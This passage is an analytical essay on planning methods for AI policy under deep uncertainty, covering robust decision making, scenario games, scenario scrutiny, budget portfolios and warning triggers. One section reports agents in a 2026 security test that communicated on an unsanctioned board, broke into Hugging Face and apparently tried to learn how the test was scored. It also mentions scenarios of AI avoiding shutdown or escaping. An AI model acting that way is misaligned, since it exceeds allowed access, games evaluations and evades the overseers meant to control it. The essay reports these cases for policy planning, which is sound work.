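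Checking factors in pairs biases the results against extreme futures. Six factors make 15 pairs, and a combination is kept only if the group accepts all 15. Suppose the group wrongly rejects one in ten pairs in which both values are unusual, and these mistakes are independent. A future with two unusual values contains one such pair, so it has a 90% chance of being kept. A future with six unusual values contains 15, so its chance is 21%. Disasters tend to need several things to go wrong together, so the check removes them more often than it removes mild futures.

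The economist G. L. S. Shackle suggested judging an outcome by how surprised someone would be if it happened, rather than by its probability. Their surprise depends on whether they know of anything that would prevent the outcome. Degrees of surprise don't have to add up to 100% as probabilities do, so planners can take another disaster seriously without giving less weight to something else. A planning group could apply this by requiring anyone who wants to rule out a future to name something that would prevent it. "Nobody else can get the chips" would be an acceptable reason, but "that would never happen" would not.

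Published AI scenarios include some extremes. The Centre for Future Generations says it chose its five scenarios to be thought-provoking and diverse as well as plausible, and they range from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. GO-Science mentions an existential threat in its outlook to 2040 for the Take-Off scenario. The scenarios cover sudden changes less well. In Slow Burn, GO-Science warns that a slowdown could leave institutions unprepared for a sudden breakthrough, but it places the breakthrough after 2030, beyond the period the scenario describes in detail.

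GO-Science also offers a separate exercise for shocks, which it divides into policies that fail, trends that stop and events that nobody expects. One of its examples is that safety checks agreed with the AI companies fail because nobody can test a general intelligence on every use. Another is that one company gets ahead and the others never catch up. Users add a shock to a scenario and ask whether it makes other scenarios more likely and what preparation would help. This is a good design because users can add a recession or a war to any of the five scenarios. Its weakness is that the exercise is optional, and a department with one afternoon for this work will probably spend it on the scenarios themselves.

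### A lake with a hidden threshold

RDM handles some sudden changes well. The best demonstration is a simulation in which Lempert and Collins compared optimal, precautionary and robust strategies for managing a lake. A town gains from development that puts phosphorus into the lake, but doesn't know how much phosphorus will suddenly turn the water murky.

*Lab 4* (2025), a university exercise, gives the equations and re-runs the model. Each year, the phosphorus in the lake is

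0.2 × last year's phosphorus + natural inflow + pollution

and the lake adds another 0.25 once it has passed the threshold, because phosphorus starts to recycle. Natural inflow averages 0.1. A unit of pollution brings a benefit of 1, and a murky lake costs 10 a year. After studying nearby lakes, the town believes the threshold is between 0.3 and 0.9, most likely about 0.8.

A strategy consists of a starting level of pollution, a maximum yearly increase and a safety margin. If the town fully trusts its estimate of the threshold, the best strategy starts with pollution of 0.31. The lake begins at 0.125, so after one year it contains 0.2 × 0.125 + 0.1 + 0.31 = 0.435. If the threshold is really 0.3, the lake has already crossed it. Stopping all pollution wouldn't reverse this, because the phosphorus would settle at (0.1 + 0.25) ÷ 0.8 = 0.44, still above the threshold.

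The table shows the total benefit over 100 years, discounted at 3% a year. The first two rows come from *Lab 4*, which could not reproduce the original article exactly, so the figures are approximate. The last row follows from the equations, because an unpolluted lake stays near 0.125 and the town gains nothing.

| Strategy | Threshold at 0.9 | Threshold at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the town's best estimate | 15 | −311 |
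| Cautious: starts at 0.01, with a wide safety margin | 7 | −17 |
| No pollution at all | 0 | About 0 |

Lempert and Collins weigh a strategy's regret under the town's best estimate against its regret if the estimate is badly wrong:

V = z × (regret if the estimate is right) + (1 − z) × (regret if it is wrong)

Here z is how much the town trusts its estimate, and a lower V is better. If the threshold can only be at 0.9 or 0.3, the figures in the table make the optimal strategy best when z is above 97%, the cautious strategy best when z is between about 70% and 97%, and a ban on pollution best when z is lower. Without the cautious strategy, a ban would be best unless z was above 95%. Adding one good middle option therefore makes the ban much harder to justify.

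Lempert and Collins considered three robust approaches, which were to give up some optimal performance in return for less sensitivity to assumptions, to do acceptably across many futures, and to keep options open. Similar strategies ranked as the most robust under all three. Lempert and Collins's preference for robust strategies depended in part on the town in their study having enough options to choose from. A government considering only two AI policies, full speed and a complete halt, would benefit much less from the method.

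The lake model also shows why waiting for evidence can fail. The town learns little about the threshold until the phosphorus is within about 0.1 of it. Under the optimal strategy, the phosphorus goes from 0.125 to 0.435 in one step, so it can pass a threshold of 0.3 before the town has learned much about it.

More uncertainty doesn't always make people more careful. *Skill (or lack thereof) of data-model fusion techniques* describes earlier work on the lake in which modelled decision makers cut pollution as the threshold became more uncertain, but went back to polluting heavily once it was so uncertain that they couldn't tell whether a cut would make any difference. Someone who argues that AI risk is too poorly understood to act on may be reasoning the same way.

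### What more runs can reach

Lempert and Collins knew that the lake had a threshold and were uncertain only about where it was. If they had left the threshold out of the model, pollution would have had benefits and no harms, and more pollution would have looked better in every run.

Finding rare combinations of factors that are in the model mostly takes enough computing time. If the computer draws futures evenly and independently, the chance that at least one of n runs lands in a region covering a share v of all futures is 1 − (1 − v)ⁿ.

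| Kind of future | Share of all futures | Chance that 1,000 runs include one | Chance that 10,000 runs include one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three factors, each in its worst tenth | 0.1% | 63% | Over 99% |
| Four factors, each in its worst tenth | 0.01% | 10% | 63% |
| Three factors, each in its worst twentieth | 0.0125% | 12% | 71% |
| Any future that depends on a missing factor | None | 0% | 0% |

Scenario discovery needs a few dozen failures to describe, so one run is not enough. To find more, analysts can sample the extremes more heavily or have an optimisation program search directly for the worst results. A group using a two-by-two matrix can't do the same, because its members would have to think of the disastrous combination of three or four factors themselves. Neither method can address the last row without outside help.

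### A test on the events of 2026

GO-Science published its updated AI scenarios on 15 June 2026. I use three developments from that year as a small test of whether the scenarios would have prepared a British official for sudden change. The test is somewhat unfair because the scenarios describe 2030, GO-Science presents them as tools and not predictions, and I chose the events knowing they had surprised people.

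"The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models came back on 1 July.

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) points to a separate breach of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, also during security tests.

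"Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP..." (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two standard assumptions about how hard certain computing problems are. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which the two researchers simplified and strengthened. On 6 October, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that compute the Fourier transform, a basic calculation in signal processing, in very slightly fewer steps than the standard method, according to Scott Aaronson's "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026). On 24 November, OpenAI proved roughly the minimum number of steps the calculation needs in a standard model of computation, as Andreas Maier reports in "The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims..." (December 2026).

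| 2026 event | Closest match in the GO-Science scenarios | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| US government forces a company to withdraw models | Take-Off: a US partnership controls access to the best systems and allies get them late | The sudden loss of models that people already use |
| Hundreds of agents cooperate in a break-in | Open Frontier: rogue systems coordinate vast numbers of copies | The same behaviour by a leading company's closed models, inside its own tests |
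| AI solves major open problems in mathematics | Augmented Growth: AI far outperforms mathematicians by 2030 | Such results in 2026 |

GO-Science's scenarios most clearly underestimated AI in mathematics. The lowest capability GO-Science considered plausible for 2030 was AI that can support discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs" or keep learning after release. In its scenarios, mathematics joins the fields where AI far outperforms experts only if progress continues at its current pace until 2030. The October proof came sixteen weeks after publication. GO-Science can fairly reply that its minimum describes science as a whole, and that mathematics is unusually easy for AI because a computer can check the answers. Progress could also stall from here. But the slowdown scenarios now describe AI that is weaker in one important respect than the AI of 2026.

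GO-Science did better at anticipating the break-in. Its scenarios included AI systems that cooperate, gather resources and avoid shutdown, but in a world where anyone can download powerful models and in one where AI outperforms human experts at almost everything. In the two scenarios closest to the present market, where a few American companies lead and progress is steady, AI systems generally act as intended. An official who used those two to plan for the risks of closed models would have had little reason to prepare for the July attack.

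GO-Science expected the US government to restrict access to the best models, but slowly and as part of an arms race. The useful question for a British hospital was what it would do if its AI supplier switched off a model for 19 days without warning. An official could have reached that question through the shocks exercise, though none of GO-Science's examples covers it.

The Centre for Future Generations wrote its European scenarios year by year, which left room for sudden events. Of its nine factors, the closest to the break-in is whether developers know how to give AI the goals they intend, and the closest to the export controls is US-China rivalry. Neither factor covers agents helping one another or a government ordering a company to withdraw a product. A group using the Diplomacy scenario would at least have discussed how an AI accident affects politics.

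An RDM study that took GO-Science's six scales as its ranges would have repeated most of these omissions. If capability were sampled evenly from 1 to 5, a quarter of the runs would fall between 1 and 2, near the level that AI has already passed in mathematics. Because capability is a single number, no run would contain AI that settles famous conjectures but still needs a person to check its office work. No run would include a 19-day withdrawal either, because the scales describe conditions in 2030, not interruptions before then. The study could usefully have found that a retraining scheme fails when capability is high and cooperation is weak, but it would have given no warning of that summer's events.

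### A measured break in the trend

The change in 2026 also shows up in pretraining loss, a score for how badly an AI model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training (lower is better). OpenAI published its record of this score in November 2026, and Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to it in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a note for METR. The score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, the score falls as much in nine months as it did in about five years at the old rate.

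Suppose analysts had run an RDM study in 2025 and varied this rate from half to twice its historical value, which would have seemed generous. Their range would have stopped at 0.044 a year, and the rate after February was 3.5 times that. A wider range would have helped only partly, because a model with one rate for the whole period can represent fast or slow progress but not a switch from one to the other. To represent a switch, the analysts would need two more factors, the date of the break and the rate after it.

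The cause of the break is disputed. In a forum post in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up this stage of training for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the break is mostly delayed catching up and may not last. Two years at the old rate come to 0.044, which the new rate covers in less than four months, so catching up to the old line can't explain the whole break. But part of gw's point is that the failed years made the old line flatter than it would have been with normal progress. The fit also depends on only 13 models, few of which came after February.

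Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan points out that the measure leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A break in loss therefore does not prove an equal break in what AI can do, and AI can improve sharply with no break in loss.

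The delay matters more to a planner than the cause. People outside OpenAI learned in November about a change that had begun in February. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, saying that it hesitated to publish because competitors can see from the figures where it stands. There were public hints, however. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, two months before the British scenarios, compared how well different curves predicted data they hadn't been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures.

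### Games

Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, observed that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. A strategy game gets around this by having other people make the decisions, some of whom are trying to win.

In Intelligence Rising, players take the parts of governments and AI companies and compete to develop advanced AI over several rounds. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues drew on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. They reported that races between developers were destabilising, players often reached international agreements that then came under strain, cybersecurity was crucial, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. These are facilitators' impressions, and a game's rules make some outcomes easier to reach than others. Still, cheating and theft came up because they served a player's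 interests, which is a better reason to include them in scenarios than someone simply having thought of them.

Repeating a game also helps players find surprises. If they have a 5% chance of finding a particular surprise in one game, the chance of finding it at least once in 43 independent games is 89%. For a surprise with a 1% chance, it is 35%. Games with similar players and the same rules are not independent, so both figures are too high. Inviting criminals' lawyers, hospital managers and professional AI testers would probably turn up more surprises than running another ten games with policy researchers.

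RAND's Day After AGI exercises adapt a format that RAND developed for nuclear crises in the 1990s. Players first deal with a crisis in an imagined future, then return to the present and decide what they wish the government had done beforehand. The second step is useful for budgeting because players have to turn a frightening scenario into a request for staff, equipment or legal powers.

Games can also be small. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 exercise in which its researchers pretended for two hours that they had AI able to do tasks that take a person about 200 hours. A ministry could do the same with its AI testing team to find out which part of the work would fall behind first.

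An important weakness of games about AI is that people play all the parts, so the AI systems tend to do what a person would do in their position. Someone playing an AI might well try to escape or seize power, but it's less likely that anyone would have had hundreds of agents attack another company mainly to find out how their test was scored.

### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) proposes that anyone who recommends a policy test it by writing a detailed, plausible story in which it makes the world better, asking at every step what happens next. The AI Futures Project distinguishes this method, which checks and strengthens one plan, from scenario planning, which explores many possible futures.

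Its most useful question is whether the world in the story is "in equilibrium", meaning everyone in it has already done whatever best serves their interests. Suppose the US and China sign an AI safety agreement in the story. Both were racing before they signed, so both have reasons to look for ways around it, and the writer has to explain what stops them.

The project describes how this changed its own plans. While writing a story in which the US and China pause AI development before AI can outperform the best human programmers, it realised that a robust agreement would need technology for checking compliance, much of which didn't exist. It went back and added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and gave the work higher priority in the present. A group planning the £1 billion budget could similarly find that inspectors are little use without a way to check compliance.

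Another example is liability law, which makes AI developers pay for the harm they cause. In the story, a leading American company has an AI that makes its research 50 times faster but may not share its developers' goals, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The company can continue and risk losing control, or stop and lose its lead. The threat of a lawsuit hardly affects that choice. The project accepts that liability may still prevent other harms, and that someone who worries mostly about criminals would write a different story.

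Scrutiny would have worked well for the June export controls. A writer examining a policy of running British hospitals on a leading American model would have asked who could interrupt the supply and why they might. Washington had the legal power and was already worried about the strongest models, so following those incentives would have given the writer a good chance of foreseeing the withdrawal. Scrutiny would probably have worked less well for the July break-in, because the agents' motive was so odd.

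The AI Futures Project itself lists several drawbacks of the method. Readers can't tell which details the writer is sure of, busy officials may not finish the story, and writing it can make the writer overconfident. The biggest danger is becoming attached to one future. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about an 11% chance of happening. The project recommends policies that would also work in many other futures, but a single story can't show whether they would. A reader's comment on the post adds that some leaders act on pride or impulse, so a story in which everyone follows their interests may leave out the moves that cause a crisis.

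Scrutiny and games therefore work best as ways to find events that the other methods can analyze. Once someone has thought of a sudden withdrawal, an RDM analyst can add its length as a factor, from zero days to a year, and find how long a hospital could cope. A matrix group can ask what the withdrawal would do in each of its four scenarios.

### Planning for the worst

Identifying a possible disaster doesn't determine how much weight planners should give it. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue that national security leaders rarely get to choose their crises. The September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each overturned an American president's plans. Officials could see many of the trends behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the most difficult forms they might take. Chorev and Predd want the government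 to work out now how it would respond if AI caused such a crisis, whether or not its leaders expect one. They write that some steps that seem unnecessary today will look obvious afterwards.

The examples given in support of worst-case planning all come from crises that happened. Governments have also prepared for many that didn't, but these are rarely written about, so the record makes worst-case planning look better than it is. Officials also have limited attention, so a ministry that treats every frightening possibility as urgent will prepare properly for none of them.

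The argument is much stronger for plans than for large spending. A small team might take a few months to write down who would decide, and with what legal power, if a leading AI model had to be shut down over a weekend. The plan would be useful after a theft, an accident or an attack, and it would take little enough work to be justified even if all three are unlikely. Building a reserve of computers for the same purpose could cost hundreds of millions of pounds, so whether it is justified depends on how likely those events are.

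AI also has at least two worst cases. Someone who most fears that a hostile state will get ahead will want American and British companies to move faster, while someone who most fears losing control of AI will want them to slow down. Planning for the worst in one case makes the other more likely. The robust strategy for the lake is a cautious one because the lake can go wrong in only one way, but a government planning for AI needs to check each precaution against the disaster it wasn't designed to prevent.

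## Choosing a portfolio and deciding when to change it

A precaution against one disaster can make another more likely, so a government can't choose the items in its £1 billion AI budget one at a time. Five options that each do well in most futures could still make a poor portfolio. The invented figures below are the losses, in billions of pounds, that three pairs of options would prevent in one future.

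| Pair | First alone | Second alone | Both | Both, compared with the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing; diplomats and inspectors | 20 | 5 | 45 | +20 |
| Testing; cyber defence | 20 | 30 | 40 | −10 |
| Cyber defence; diplomats and inspectors | 30 | 5 | 28 | −7 |

Testing and inspectors complement each other, because inspectors need to know which models are dangerous. Testing and cyber defence are partial substitutes, because a model that testers stop cannot go on to attack a hospital. Inspectors and cyber defence undermine each other. If the cyber defence staff break into a rival's computers to look for threats, the rival will be less willing to admit inspectors, and the government does worse with both than with cyber defence alone.

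Five options make only ten pairs, so a planning group could fill in this table in a morning. It would need a separate table for each kind of future, though, because inspectors add nothing to testing without a treaty.

Options can also fail together. Suppose three options each fail in 20% of futures. All three fail together in 0.8% of futures if the failures are unrelated, but in 20% if they have the same cause. Testing, safety research and inspectors could easily fail for the same reason, because all three need access to the leading companies' models. If those companies deny outsiders access, the government loses most of the value of all three.

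An option that looks poor by itself may therefore belong in the portfolio. The legal power to shut down a computing centre would be useless in most futures, so a group that kept only the options that help in every future would drop it. But the power costs little, and it might still work in the futures where the other three options have failed.

### Twenty options for Europe

The Centre for Future Generations, which wrote the five European scenarios, used them in 2026 to choose a portfolio. *AI Preparedness* began with more than forty policy options and kept twenty. Seven staff members rated each option from 1 to 3 for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty. They also judged how it would do in each scenario, said how confident they were in it, and voted for their ten favourites. An option got a warning flag if at least three staff members saw serious downsides in particular scenarios.

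The choices are mostly sensible. They include hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, using AI to defend critical infrastructure, and setting up zones where companies can get permission for data centres quickly. Each comes with a note on its role in the scenarios, so a reader can see what it is for and argue with it. The zones, for example, are "critical" in Arms Race and Takeoff and "valuable" in Plateau.

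The notes don't specify when an option would fail. CFG reports that getting permission for a data centre in Europe can take more than 48 months. It also writes that in Takeoff, the scenario where AI automates its own development, Europe must already have the capacity it needs. The zones would therefore help in Takeoff only if they open before it starts. An RDM analyst would treat both dates as uncertain and look for combinations in which the zones open too late.

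Cost is missing too, except as part of the difficulty rating. A minister with enough money for six options would probably start with the six that CFG rates "very urgent", but CFG's summary and conclusion name different sets, with only four options in common. The summary adds expert hiring and research on making AI models harder to misuse, while the conclusion adds simpler digital regulation and Europe's position in the chip industry. This may be only an editing slip, but it shows how little separates the options near the "very urgent" cutoff.

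The ratings didn't test CFG's most important claim about the portfolio, which is that the twenty options work as a system and doing only some of them may bring little benefit. CFG therefore tells governments not to pick and choose among them. For instance, a shared European AI laboratory would need the computing power from the zones. According to the annex, the method doesn't capture how one option changes the value of another.

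If the options depend on one another that much, the portfolio is fragile. CFG calls the six urgent actions in its summary a necessary prerequisite for later ones. If each of the six had an independent 80% chance of happening, the chance of getting all six would be 0.8⁶, or 26%. The real odds could be worse, since CFG rates one of the six, a single European capital market, as both politically unpromising and very difficult. Governments should expect the portfolio to fail unless it works better when only partly carried out than CFG suggests.

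An RDM study could find out which. Six options make 64 possible packages, counting the empty one, and running all of them through 1,000 futures would take 64,000 runs. The model would need rough ranges for each option's cost, delivery time and dependence on the others. Even without a model, the seven evaluators could have rated the 64 packages in five scenarios. That would have taken 320 judgements each, about as many as they made when they rated forty options on three scales and in five scenarios.

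### Portfolios for getting through a crisis

A government can also build its portfolio around the disasters it most needs to survive. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) proposes this for the United States. Frelinger and Mueller worry that a country expecting a permanent advantage from reaching AGI first might race recklessly or start a war. Their strategy is to make the American AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. It aims to leave leaders as many long-term options as possible, whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it.

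This gives a clear order of priority without requiring a forecast. For the £1 billion budget, it would favour cyber defence and emergency planning. It offers much less guidance on jobs, because it is built around conflict between states.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr suggests a related mix of American and Chinese promises not to attack each other's AI projects, better intelligence on AI progress, continued investment, and resilience across society. Better intelligence would reinforce the promises, which are easier to trust when each side can see what the other is doing. But his version of resilience includes hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry, and inspectors can't check hidden computing centres. A government that wants both resilience and a treaty would have to decide which sites to hide and which to declare.

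*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* describes in more detail what officials would need to be able to do. It lists 65 capabilities, each defined as an action and a target, such as containing a model that is already in use. It covers four classes of crisis: biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and the use of AI to concentrate power. For each class, the team looked for scenarios covering all eight combinations of three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm is intended. They did this to avoid a lopsided set like the one American emergency planners once used, in which 12 of 15 scenarios involved terrorism.

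Raters decide whether a capability applies to a crisis, whether the government could use it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They score its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. A government can apply any of five decision rules to the same ratings. One favours capabilities that help in many scenarios without backfiring, and another is based only on the worst cases.

The pilot covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and no more than two people rated each one. Most of the rules produced similar rankings, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. This is encouraging because a government could start work before agreeing on its attitude to risk. But four of the five rules accept any capability that scores at least 2 for effectiveness, so they were likely to agree. Under the other rule, which requires a 3, mobilising institutions qualified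 in only 4% of scenarios, and containing a model in use came first with 32%.

Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitutes, so one gap would ruin the response. If each of the 12 has a 90% chance of being ready, and the chances are independent, the government has all of them only 28% of the time. Making one certain to be ready raises this to 31%, while getting all 12 to 99% raises it to 89%. A planner who funded only the 11 highest-rated capabilities would therefore be almost unprepared for these scenarios.

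The worst cases required only a few capabilities that the other cases did not, namely containing computing power, models, deployments and infrastructure. The team considers its rankings tentative, but if a fuller study finds the same pattern, protection against the worst cases could be one of the cheaper parts of a portfolio.

### Four portfolios for a river

The Bureau of Reclamation's study of the Colorado River gives an example of a portfolio that analysts could quantify. The study applied two main tests to the river system in each of roughly 24,000 futures. The upper states had to send the lower states at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year (about 9 cubic kilometres), averaged over ten years, and the surface of Lake Mead had to stay more than 1,000 feet above sea level.

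Scenario discovery showed that the existing rules left the lower states at risk when two conditions held together: long-term flow averaging less than 15 million acre-feet a year, and an eight-year drought averaging less than 13 million. Similar conditions appear in the historical record.

The people with a stake in the river then built four portfolios from options such as farm water savings, recycling and desalination.

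| Portfolio | Contents |
|---|---|
| A. Inclusive | Every option that is in B or C |
| B. Reliability | Options that best secure the water supply |
| C. Environment | Options that best protect the river |
| D. Common | Only the options that are in both B and C |

People who disagree about whether to favour supply or the environment can start on Portfolio D while they argue about the rest. Similarly, when officials divide an AI budget, those who fear hostile states and those who fear losing control of AI could each write a portfolio and first fund the measures that appear in both. These would probably include better security against the theft of models.

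Each portfolio was a list of options ranked by water yielded per dollar, instead of a fixed schedule. Each simulated year, the model checked the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell and the flow over the previous five years. When these fell below set values, it started the next option on the list. The same portfolio therefore cost little in wet futures and much more in dry ones. The analysts could also change the set values. In one future they showed, a more aggressive setting started work earlier and kept Lake Mead above 1,000 feet.

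Options can affect one another here too, so ranking them by yield per dollar can be misleading. Cities that save water indoors produce less wastewater to recycle, so the second option bought may yield less than listed.

The study didn't settle how to run the river. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Final Environmental Impact Statement* (2026), the operating guidelines adopted in 2007 were not robust enough, and the reservoirs stayed low despite almost continuous drought measures. The Bureau's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) explains how it compared possible replacements by how well they held up across a wide range of flows and by the flows at which each would fail. After four years of talks, the seven states still hadn't agreed on one. The analysis could show what each plan would sacrifice, but it couldn't make Arizona or Colorado agree to give up water. Negotiators of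 an AI treaty would face the same problem with less quantitative evidence.

### Signposts, triggers and prepared actions

The river portfolios are adaptive plans, meaning they specify in advance how they will change. Such a plan has actions that start now, signposts to watch, a trigger value for each signpost, and a prepared action that starts when the trigger is reached. RDM analysts find candidate signposts among the conditions in which a policy fails.

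In dynamic adaptive planning, planners start with a basic policy and list the ways it could fail. They can take hedging actions, which limit the damage if a failure occurs, or shaping actions, which make the failure less likely. In the AI budget, cyber defence is mainly a hedging action and diplomacy is mainly a shaping action. Planners then choose signposts to monitor the dangers that remain.

Policy pathways also show how long each policy is expected to keep working and what can follow it. Voluntary testing of AI models, for example, works until an important company refuses. Compulsory testing could replace it, but might take two years to pass into law. A government that starts drafting the law only when a company refuses could therefore go two years without tests, and longer if it has also let its testing staff go. Drawing the pathways on one page makes it easy to see which small decisions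 today would block other options later.

An adaptive version of the AI budget might look like this. The values are invented, except the triggers for testing and safety research, which follow examples in the RAND review of AGI forecasts by Sarma and colleagues.

| Option | Start now | Signpost | Trigger | Prepared action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Hire a permanent team and draft a testing law | Software projects that AI finishes alone | Projects lasting several weeks | Bring in compulsory tests before release |
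| Safety research | Fund it steadily | Share of AI research that AI does | More than half | Move money to questions that need answers within a year |
| Cyber defence | Repair the weakest public systems | Time from discovery of a software flaw to the first attack | Under a day for three months | Give hospitals emergency staff and offline backups |
| Help for workers | Pass the law and build the payment system | Unemployment among office workers | Up two points in six months | Start payments automatically |
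| Diplomats and inspectors | Train a small team | American and Chinese talks on limits | Both governments announce talks | Offer the team for joint trials of inspection |

### Which policies depend on the date

Sarma and colleagues separate policies that are useful whenever advanced AI arrives from policies that depend on a particular timeline. Technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking progress, and forums for international coordination are useful whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050, and even if it comes from a different kind of technology. Strict near-term safety requirements depend on short timelines, while a wait-and-see policy on jobs depends on long ones. Sarma and colleagues ask officials to state these assumptions openly and set up a way to revisit them.

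It also recommends timing each response to suit its subject. Security measures should respond to what AI can do in tests before release, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Support for research and infrastructure should continue steadily, since stopping and restarting it wastes years. Help for workers can respond to measured job losses, but governments have to build the payment and retraining systems beforehand. CFG similarly argues that governments should prepare for a loss of income tax while the job market is still stable.

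For the £1 billion, this means paying for testing staff early and holding back most of the money meant for workers until the data show a need. Holding back that money is the riskier part. If AI replaced many office workers within a few months, the jobs they were retraining for might not exist, as the review acknowledges.

The review gives mixed advice on triggers. Its summary recommends "explicit triggers for reassessment" and gives the two examples in the table, but a later chapter warns against treating indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional examinations and outgrown tests designed to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy much. The right threshold is hard to choose in advance, and people dispute what it means once AI reaches it.

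These positions are compatible if a trigger starts a process with a deadline. For instance, when AI completes a project lasting several weeks, ministers might have 30 days to bring in compulsory tests or publish their reasons for not doing so. This leaves room for judgement but makes it harder for officials to let a milestone pass without a decision. An automatic trigger is still better for payments to workers, where a mistake is tolerable and delay hurts people.

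An ambiguous trigger matters more when the prepared action is more drastic. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that great powers should be ready to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. Mazarr objects that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack, so each side would watch the other with near-paranoia and could start a war by mistake.

Uncertain thresholds also make it harder for countries and companies to work together. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments in which groups had to pool money to avoid a simulated climate disaster. When players didn't know where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted to cooperate. Mengesha, who also worked on the capability-planning proposal, recommends a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers and governments would file their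 plans for specified crises. Each could then see what the others would do without first agreeing on how likely each crisis is. The plans would need penalties to be credible, and Mengesha suggests bonds that a company would forfeit if it failed to act.

### Whether warning can come early enough

A trigger is useful only if the prepared action takes effect before the danger arrives. Suppose officials want new safeguards in place by the time AI can do a project that takes a person a year, or about 2,000 hours. Sarma and colleagues report that the length of research-like tasks that AI can complete alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the signpost doubles every D months and the response takes L months, the trigger should be

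2,000 ÷ 2^(L ÷ D) hours

| Time needed to respond | Trigger if the doubling time is 7 months | Trigger if the doubling time is 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1,104 hours | 707 hours |
| 12 months | 610 hours | 250 hours |
| 24 months | 186 hours | 31 hours |

A government that needs 24 months to put safeguards in place and expects the seven-month doubling time to continue would set its trigger at 186 hours. If the doubling time then shortened to four months, AI would reach 2,000 hours less than 14 months after the trigger, and the safeguards would be 10 months late. A government that needed only six months, with a trigger of 1,104 hours, would be less than three months late. Paying to shorten the response, for example by drafting the law in advance, therefore also reduces the delay if the forecast is wrong.

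The response time includes the delay before anyone outside a company knows what has happened. OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling faster in February 2026, but outsiders didn't learn of this until November. A nine-month delay turns a six-month plan into a 15-month plan. Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant early sign of a sudden jump, but companies hold the best data on it. Requiring companies to report it promptly might do more for the budget than another forecasting study.

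Warnings can also be wrong. If a signpost catches 90% of real emergencies and gives a false alarm in 10% of quiet years, and an emergency has a 5% chance of occurring each year, an alarm will sound in 14% of years and only about a third of the alarms will be real. Mengesha notes that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed warnings let harm build up. The first prepared action should therefore be one that officials won't regret taking three times for each real emergency, such as sending testers to a company. They can save the expensive steps until a second, independent sign appears.

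The five options differ in how likely the government is to get useful warning. Job losses usually appear in the statistics while there is still time to help most of the people affected. Talks between governments take months. A model may be stolen or an AI system may escape with no usable warning, so the government has to pay for protection against these in advance.

### How often to repeat the analysis

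The Bureau of Reclamation expected its 2007 guidelines to last nearly 20 years, and agencies added drought plans in 2019. The Bureau's proposed replacement is a ten-year framework that sets thresholds and ranges and leaves room for a later agreement among the states. This pace of revision is reasonable for managing a river.

AI planners need to repeat their work much more often. GO-Science's assumption about AI and breakthroughs lasted sixteen weeks, and the Centre for Future Generations spent about eight months writing its scenarios, so a full repeat could be out of date before publication. Sarma and colleagues say annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, and recommend following several indicators in real time. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* recommends repeating the work whenever conditions cross agreed signposts. Doing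 so with expert ratings would be laborious, because the raters would have to divide up 2,080 combinations of 65 capabilities and the intended 32 scenarios.

A practical compromise is a short check every three months for assumptions that no longer hold. If capability has moved outside the sampled range, analysts can widen the range and rerun the model. They need to meet with the whole group again only if the ranking of the portfolios changes or someone proposes a factor the model lacks.

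These checks need their own money. Mengesha warns that without continuous funding, live indicators become occasional check-ins that give no early warning. Monitoring at £10 million a year would take 5% of the budget, which is easier to defend than a £200 million scheme that continues for years after its assumptions have failed.

### The charge that robust portfolios are bland and costly

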